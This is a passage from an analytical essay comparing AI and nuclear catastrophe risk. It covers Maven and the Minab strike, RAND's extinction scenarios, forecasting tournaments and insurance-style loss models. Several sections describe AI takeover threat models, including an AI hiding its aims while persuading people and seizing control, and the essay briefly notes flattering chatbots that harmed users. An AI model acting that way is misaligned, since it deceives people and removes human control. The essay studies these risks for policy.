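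The cases of leaded petrol and CFCs weaken the third premise, because time to respond is useful only if people learn of the harm and agree on what to do. They don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion as stated, since neither caused a sudden catastrophe.

### Armies, attackers and shared suppliers

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because much of it is secret and its dynamics need separate study, so they don't answer the claim that AI could make nuclear war more likely. To extend their argument to military AI, they would have to show that armed forces also adopt AI slowly and correct their mistakes in time.

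Even in civilian life, attackers can skip most of the slow stages of adoption, because a criminal group has no regulator to satisfy and no factory to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop attackers at the point of attack, for example with filters that catch fraudulent emails, and they expect AI to help defenders find software flaws first. But they also say that large organizations change slowly, and many defenders are large organizations. Slow adoption by defenders makes society less safe, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt AI defences is exposed to AI attacks for five years. Defenders do better when a few firms can protect many customers at once, as the largest web hosts did in the PHP emergency.

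Narayanan and Kapoor concede a third gap, which is that a supplier might be so large that its failure would harm everyone before the market could punish it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They also warn that when many products run on one model, a flaw in the model exposes all of them.

Slow diffusion limits how fast an AI supplier wins customers, but not how fast it can change the product they already use. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses the episode to dispute the claim that fear of errors keeps AI from spreading. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions. A power failure would be much more serious than a chatbot's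 insults, but a utility's supplier could send out an untested update just as fast.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Surveys give some support to the second premise. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

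These figures came four years after the release of ChatGPT. Four years after Edison's first power station opened, hardly any factories ran on electricity. But this comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because a business can count as a user if a few employees consult a chatbot, whereas the electrical figures measure the share of factory power that was electric. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but at most 3.5% of working hours involved it.

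The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, thinks such averages are the wrong measure. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. In 2025 it cited surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Many of the doctors had started typing in treatment plans without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. The project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

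Which adopters matter depends on how far the harm can travel. Suppose each of 100 organizations has a 1% chance per year of adopting a dangerous AI system. If each can hurt only its own customers, about one organization's customers are in danger each year, and the rest are safe. If any one of them could bring down a network that all 100 share, the chance that at least one adopts such a system in a given year is

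1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The typical organization is equally cautious in both cases. So for nuclear war and shared infrastructure, what the least careful important user does with AI is more informative than the share of businesses that use it.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is one example of how quickly AI can spread in deadly work. The military started the project in 2017 to analyse drone and reconnaissance images automatically, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was using it by March 2026. That took nine years, which is still much faster than the electrification of factories.

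In the war with Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with which weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

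The military was using Maven before it could match human analysts. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for humans. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved by 2026, but these figures are inconsistent with the claim that organizations use AI for serious work only after it has proved reliable.

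On February 28, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Both counts exceed California's size threshold of 50 but are far below 10 million.

People disagree about AI's part in the strike:

- Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed humans, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March.
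- Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its computer systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times account in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* summarizes that report under a headline that puts the blame on AI much more flatly.
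- Maven had recommended the site as a target, Bloomberg also reported, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

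Most of these accounts are compatible. Outdated records could have led the software to recommend the school as a target, and a hurried officer could have approved it. It is harder to tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Human planners with the same records might have made the same mistake. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner without AI, killing 290 people. A system that had connected the analyst's note to the target list might even have prevented the strike on the school.

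Speed is the main reason to think that AI made a difference. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each one. But checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military could spare them, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. Careful checking was still possible, but AI allowed commanders to order more strikes than their checkers could handle.

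The aftermath of the strike counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise more than the strike itself does. About three weeks later, Bloomberg described a Pentagon memo that would give Maven stable, long-term funding. Nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An error leads to better rules only if someone investigates it and the organization is willing to change. Here, the military chose to expand Maven before the public could learn what had gone wrong.

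### Speculative risks and the risk of nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and better measurements soon resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on choices that people have yet to make, and no measurement today could reduce its probability to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of AI catastrophically defying its makers' intentions speculative.

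The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters have no agreed way to calculate the chance of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The project also compares the treatment of speculative risks with early complacency about COVID-19. In March 2020 some commentators thought a pandemic unlikely because predicting one required several unproven assumptions, all of which turned out to be true.

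The distinction makes sense, but it matters less for decisions than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI threat is real, and a real threat of this kind has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade. The chance of a catastrophe is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, the same as for a threat that certainly exists and has a 0.5% chance. A government deciding how many emergency supplies to buy for the decade should treat the two alike. The difference is that research could show the first threat to be either nonexistent or ten times worse than it looks, which makes research on it especially valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend more research. They mainly object to governments restricting people's freedom on the strength of probabilities that vary enormously from one forecaster to the next.

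Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks gives no reason to dismiss the argument that AI amplifies the danger of nuclear war. That danger exists without AI, and by their definition it isn't speculative. How much AI increases or reduces it remains uncertain.

### Common ground with the AI 2027 team

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms humans at virtually every task within a few years. The project became Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponent. In November the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

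They agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if people develop and deploy such AI within the next decade, it will not be normal at all. So they disagree mainly about dates. In the statement, three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their middle estimates for strong AGI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts sharply earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think such AI could emerge only through long real-world experience, which would limit the pace.

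Both sides say that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centres. They also want developers to report on their safety measures and outside auditors to check them. These recommendations apply whichever side is right about the future. But a ban on autonomous control wouldn't cover a system that only advises, as Maven did at Minab.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also narrow their thesis to the idea that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society, so people can intervene at many points. They call this a very weak claim. It is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that people will intervene in time. They add that the social effects of AI are hard to predict, and that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users.

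### Resilience as a policy

Even if people can't foresee which failures AI will cause, they can still prepare to limit and repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to policies that try to limit how many people or organizations control powerful AI. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. These measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions proved wrong.

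Narayanan and Kapoor's more controversial proposals are to encourage competition, including the open release of models, and to spread authority among several regulators. Operators can use an open model as a fallback, but attackers can use it too, and no supplier can withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and say governments should be ready to change course.

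Resilience works best against failures that leave most of society intact. Spare transformers and hand-operated valves can shorten a blackout, and cash can keep shops open when card payments fail. Food stocks could save many people from famine after a nuclear war, but nothing could undo the deaths from the explosions, so governments have to prevent that kind of harm.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to it. Many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics take only the power seriously, while defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and expect AI to keep improving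 quickly and human institutions to limit the speed of its effects.

They also take the idea that AI could automate AI research more seriously than the 2025 essay did. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, but a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

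Kapoor and colleagues now want serious reform of the institutions that slow AI down. In medicine, they ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. This is reasonable, but it complicates the original argument, because some of the delays they want to remove also give people time to catch mistakes. A government that shortens those delays would need some other way to find out whether its country could cope with a failure. It could, for example, require each water company to run for a week every year with its AI systems switched off.

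## How analysts have ranked the threats

A government has limited money to spend on preventing nuclear war, protecting power grids and making AI safer, so it needs a way to rank the dangers. Analysts have mainly used four methods: looking for scenarios that could kill everyone, assessing hazards side by side, collecting probabilities from forecasters, and borrowing the techniques insurers use to price disasters. The methods measure different things, so nuclear war can rank above AI in one study and below it in another without either being wrong.

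### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

For RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would have refuted this hypothesis, and they looked for one in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

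In the nuclear case, they imagined an AI system that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, and judged that some people would most likely survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the warheads hit the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

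"Survivable" here means only that the species survives. A war that killed five billion people would count as survivable, even though its death toll would be 500 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe.

Vermeer's team did consider disease a plausible extinction threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Some forecasters count a population below 5,000 as extinction, which would mean fewer than one survivor for every 1.6 million people. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to that, and that AI could help spread them quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

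The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI system had a few hundred million tonnes of them made in secret, the whole planet could become uninhabitable.

In all three cases the AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that an AI unable to do any one of these would fail, but that someone might create one that could do all four, perhaps unintentionally. Extinction by AI would therefore be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such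 an uncertain danger, and recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases and watching more closely for pandemics.

None of these scenarios could happen by accident, so the method leaves out most of what the amplification argument covers, including the garbled missile warning and the faulty update. RAND's finding that nuclear war would be an ineffective way to exterminate humanity is no reason for a defence ministry to worry less about AI in its warning centres.

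The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, criticized the RAND report for understating the risk. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that a hostile AI would not need to kill everyone at once, because it could take control first and kill the survivors later, by any method and over any length of time. To show that taking control may require few deaths, it cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million. The Observatory also sees no reason why an AI much cleverer than RAND's analysts would limit itself to the three methods they considered.

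One reader commented below the essay that RAND had deliberately asked a narrower question, about which techniques could cause extinction, and that a critic should name a specific technique RAND had missed. That is fair, but so is the main objection that survivors of a nuclear war can rebuild only if nothing stops them. RAND's reasoning therefore doesn't show that humanity would be safe under a hostile AI.

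But the Rotterdam example makes control look too easy. German troops had already invaded, Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, and the occupiers needed soldiers, police and Dutch officials to run the country until the Allies defeated them five years later. An AI system would need something similar to hold on to power, so two of Vermeer's four requirements, physical control and human help, would still apply.

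RAND has also used scenarios to study a less extreme outcome, major war. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, published in November 2025, concluded that its scenarios were unlikely to trigger such a war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages attack, and institutions and human oversight limit the danger further. These restraints have worked for decades. But people who argue that AI increases the danger of nuclear war largely argue that it could weaken these restraints, so the restraints' past success is weaker evidence than it seems.

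### Hazards side by side

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the first assessment at RAND. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets.

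The act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The definition sets no numerical threshold. The act defines existential risk more narrowly than usual, as a risk that could end in human extinction.

For nuclear war, the assessment covers deaths, social instability, disruption of government, economic destruction, damage to ecosystems and the loss of human abilities. It then considers how uncertain the risk is, how it might change in the next decade and what people could do about it. This is more useful to officials than a single score. For example, nobody can make a supervolcano less likely to erupt, so money spent on that hazard has to go towards surviving an eruption, whereas governments can lower the chance of nuclear war itself.

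The assessment lists AI as one of the six hazards but also covers how AI could amplify the others, for instance by supplying information that makes an attack possible. AI and nuclear war are therefore overlapping categories, which makes them awkward to compare.

Four months before RAND published its assessment, CNAS (2024) said that debates about large AI risks were too confused and fragmented for policymakers to decide which threats to tackle first. RAND partly addressed this problem by examining AI alongside older hazards. Both reports describe the AI of 2024, so they are now more useful for showing how to assess the risk than for judging how large it is.

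### What the forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the probabilities of an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one on the same scale, which neither RAND report does. From June to October 2022, it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't yet be scored for accuracy, so the organizers paid participants for persuasive written reasons and for predicting one another's forecasts.

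The table gives the median forecast, the middle one when a group's answers are sorted by size. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

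The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. These answers are consistent if a nuclear war would leave some people alive, as Vermeer's team also concluded, but a hostile AI might keep killing until no one was left.

The experts ranked AI first at both thresholds. But AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear weapons, so the ranking may partly reflect differences between the two groups. The superforecasters' ranking avoids this problem because the same people judged both risks.

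The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that few participants changed their minds, even though it paid them to persuade one another. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from general pessimism, which would distort the absolute figures more than the ranking.

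The makeup of the groups may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have taken the subject more seriously than those who left.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of an extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in odds. Specialists who already have a number in mind are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has shown how much less.

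The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the shorter-range forecasts with what happened, covering the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones. The early results therefore don't show which group to trust about 2100.

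There is reason to doubt the superforecasters' ranking. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. When a follow-up question asked superforecasters to assume that AI matching or transforming human work would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction from AI from 0.225% to 1%, so their low figures depended partly on expecting slow progress. If their estimate of an AI catastrophe doubled from 2.13% to 4.26%, it would exceed the figure for nuclear weapons.

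Ranking dangers also differs from ranking where to spend money. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000. After the tournament, the superforecasters were asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks, and they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was more neglected but that nuclear weapons needed more money overall.

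In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute also asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. On that question the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, because many of the sceptics thought AI might eventually do terrible harm but doubted that it would do so soon.

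### Turning scenarios into losses

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a disaster only if someone has thought to ask about it. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It aims to move as many as possible out of the last group, and warns that analysts will otherwise assume the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

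They propose that one team write a detailed scenario and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost. A coordinating body would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and ask for another scenario. Because the two groups are separate, the writers can describe the worst case even if the underwriters then judge it close to impossible.

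American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive, and the wind speed and direction, so that each insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers downwind. The exercise mainly covers losses, and Carpenter and colleagues would add an estimate of how often each scenario would occur.

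If a type of event happens *λ* times a year on average, and the average loss is *ξ*, then the expected loss per year is *λ* × *ξ*. Carpenter and colleagues give no figures for Atlanta, so these are illustrative. If the underwriters expect such a bomb once in 500 years and an average loss of $20 billion, the expected yearly loss is

0.002 × $20 billion = $40 million.

That average is misleading by itself, since in almost every year the loss would be zero. The spread depends on how much the loss varies from one bombing to another. If the standard deviation of that loss, *σ*, is $10 billion, the variance of the yearly total is

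*λ*(*σ*² + *ξ*²) = 0.002 × (10² + 20²) = 1,

in squared billions of dollars. Its square root, the standard deviation of the yearly total, is $1 billion, or 25 times the expected loss. An insurer that had put aside $40 million a year for ten years would have $400 million when the bomb went off and would owe about $20 billion.

The model also puts a price on failing to imagine an event. Let *π* be the fraction of the risk that an analyst would take into account without any formal exercise. If *π* is 25%, the analyst's error is

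(*π* − 1) × *λ* × *ξ* = −0.75 × $40 million = −$30 million a year.

The same arithmetic can rank an AI-related payment failure against a nuclear war that AI helps to start. If the payment failure happens once in ten years and costs $5 billion, and the war happens once in 10,000 years and costs $10 trillion, their expected losses are $500 million and $1 billion a year, so the war ranks first. If the underwriters had put the war at once in 30,000 years instead, its expected loss would be $333 million a year and the payment failure would rank first. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those two frequencies. Anyone concerned only with losses of $10 trillion or more would leave out the payment failure, however often it happens.

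Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their basic model treats events as independent, but attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new technique, and damage to a power grid would also hurt financial markets. Writers may favour vivid scenarios over likely ones. An AI system that knew which attacks people had prepared for might choose a different one, so some scenarios might have to stay secret.

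More fundamentally, nothing corrects the underwriters' estimates. The model allows for errors in their loss estimates but mostly assumes that these average out to zero. A shared bias would not average out, and no catastrophe of the relevant kind has occurred to expose it. Insurers price fires and storms well because they pay thousands of claims for them. They have never paid a claim for a nuclear war, and their ordinary policies exclude one. For that threat, the method's main benefit may be the scenario itself, which can reveal a step that a government could block.

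### Harms that combine

The methods so far mostly take threats one at a time. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales considers what might happen if several occurred together. Bales argues that AI will cause several different harms, that these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that this future is plausible enough to study, not that it is the most probable one.

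The argument depends mostly on the second part, which Bales supports by describing how one harm could weaken a society's response to another. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that leaves the state less able to act. Repeated cyberattacks could use up the money and staff needed for other emergencies, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little to spare. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could stop the public from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

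Bales then describes three ways in which a weakened society might lose its future for good. A few people or states could gain lasting control. Governments and companies could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back. AI systems could also seize power that a healthier society would have denied them. Bales adds in a footnote that a weaker society would also be more exposed to nuclear war and pandemics.

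Bales sets aside the ways AI could help. Bales accepts that a spectacular accident might lead to rules that prevent worse ones, and better AI defences might free staff who would otherwise be busy dealing with cyberattacks. The model therefore shows how a series of harms could build on one another, but it can't be used to compare the chance of that with the chance of a nuclear war.

The rankings have a related bias, because a forecasting question with a time limit can miss a disaster that builds up from lesser harms. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes these accumulative catastrophes from decisive ones, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". If overlapping crises killed 1.5% of the population every year, about 7% would die in five years, too few to count as a catastrophe in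 the tournament. After 20 years, about 26% would have died.

More recent work also looks at how the dangers affect one another. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, treats AI as a general-purpose technology that changes how global risks emerge, spread and interact, including in biology, cyber operations and nuclear stability. This approach reflects how AI amplifies other dangers better than a list that treats AI and nuclear war separately, but it makes the dangers harder to rank because analysts have to decide where to count a disaster with several causes.

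### Counting the same war twice

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 1,000 people in a normal year, and an epidemic would kill 100,000 if the hospitals were working. If both happen at once, 300,000 die. Without the cyberattack, the toll would have been 200,000 lower, and without the epidemic, it would have been 299,000 lower. If each event is blamed for all the deaths its absence would have prevented, the two figures add up to 499,000, although only 300,000 people died.

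In a footnote, Bales warns against this kind of double counting, which affects comparisons between AI and nuclear war. If an AI system garbles a missile warning and a nuclear war follows, both AI and nuclear weapons contributed to every death. The same problem can arise within a list of AI risks. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets a threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and compares six kinds of risk. They include geopolitical risk and the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A war in which AI both worsened a crisis and helped an attacker obtain a weapon could fall under either. Chin describes weapons risk as intentional, so an accidental nuclear war would have to go in another category, even though it would involve the same weapons.

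The correct way to combine overlapping risks is to subtract the overlap once:

P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both).

The tournament experts' median estimates were 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons. If five percentage points of each, a figure invented for this example, were nuclear wars that AI helped to cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 15% rather than 20%. An analyst who counted those wars under AI would rank AI first, while one who counted them only under nuclear weapons would rank nuclear weapons first, by 8% to 7%.

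| Where AI-related nuclear wars count | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Under both headings | 12% | 8% |
| Under AI only | 12% | 3% |
| Under nuclear weapons only | 7% | 8% |

AI ranks first under two of the rules and second under the third, even though the forecasts are the same under all three. Loss models have the same difficulty, since Carpenter and colleagues can add up the risks of separate scenarios only if the scenarios don't overlap. If one scenario is an AI error in a warning centre and another is a nuclear war from any cause, adding their losses counts some wars twice.

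It would be clearer to give separate figures, which in this example would be 5% for nuclear wars that involve AI, 3% for nuclear wars that don't, and 7% for AI catastrophes without nuclear weapons. A government could then count the 5% overlap as a reason for better warning software or for smaller arsenals, since each could prevent the same war. But it couldn't add the two benefits together, because that would count the same lives twice.

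### How much depends on the threshold

The table sets the rankings beside the thresholds and assumptions behind them.

| Method | Threshold | Ranking | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction scenarios (Vermeer) | Every human dead | Disease and extreme heating are likelier than nuclear war to achieve it | AI is trying to kill everyone |
| Homeland Security assessment (Van Abel and colleagues) | Serious harm to civilization worldwide, with no number | AI is both a hazard and an amplifier of others | Analysts can usefully assess hazards one at a time |
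| Tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dead within five years | Nuclear weapons above AI | Skill at short-range forecasts extends to 2100 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | AI above nuclear weapons | The same |
| Tournament, experts | Either of those two | AI above nuclear weapons | Specialists judge their own fields without bias |
| Loss modelling (Carpenter and colleagues) | None, because every loss counts | Depends on the underwriters' figures | The underwriters' errors average out |
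| Combined harms (Bales) | Existential catastrophe | None, but combinations deserve study beside AI takeover | Harms do more damage together than apart |

The tournament kept the participants and the deadline the same, so it shows how much the threshold matters. The ratio of the superforecasters' figure for AI to their figure for nuclear weapons was 0.53 for the death of a tenth of humanity and 5.1 for extinction. AI therefore looked almost ten times as dangerous relative to nuclear weapons when the threshold was extinction. The difference between superforecasters and experts was smaller. The experts' ratio was 1.5 for a tenth of humanity, about three times the superforecasters', and 5.5 for extinction, almost the same as theirs.

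The threshold explains much less about how likely people think these disasters are. The experts' estimates of the chance of extinction were between seven and eight times as high as the superforecasters', for both AI and nuclear weapons.
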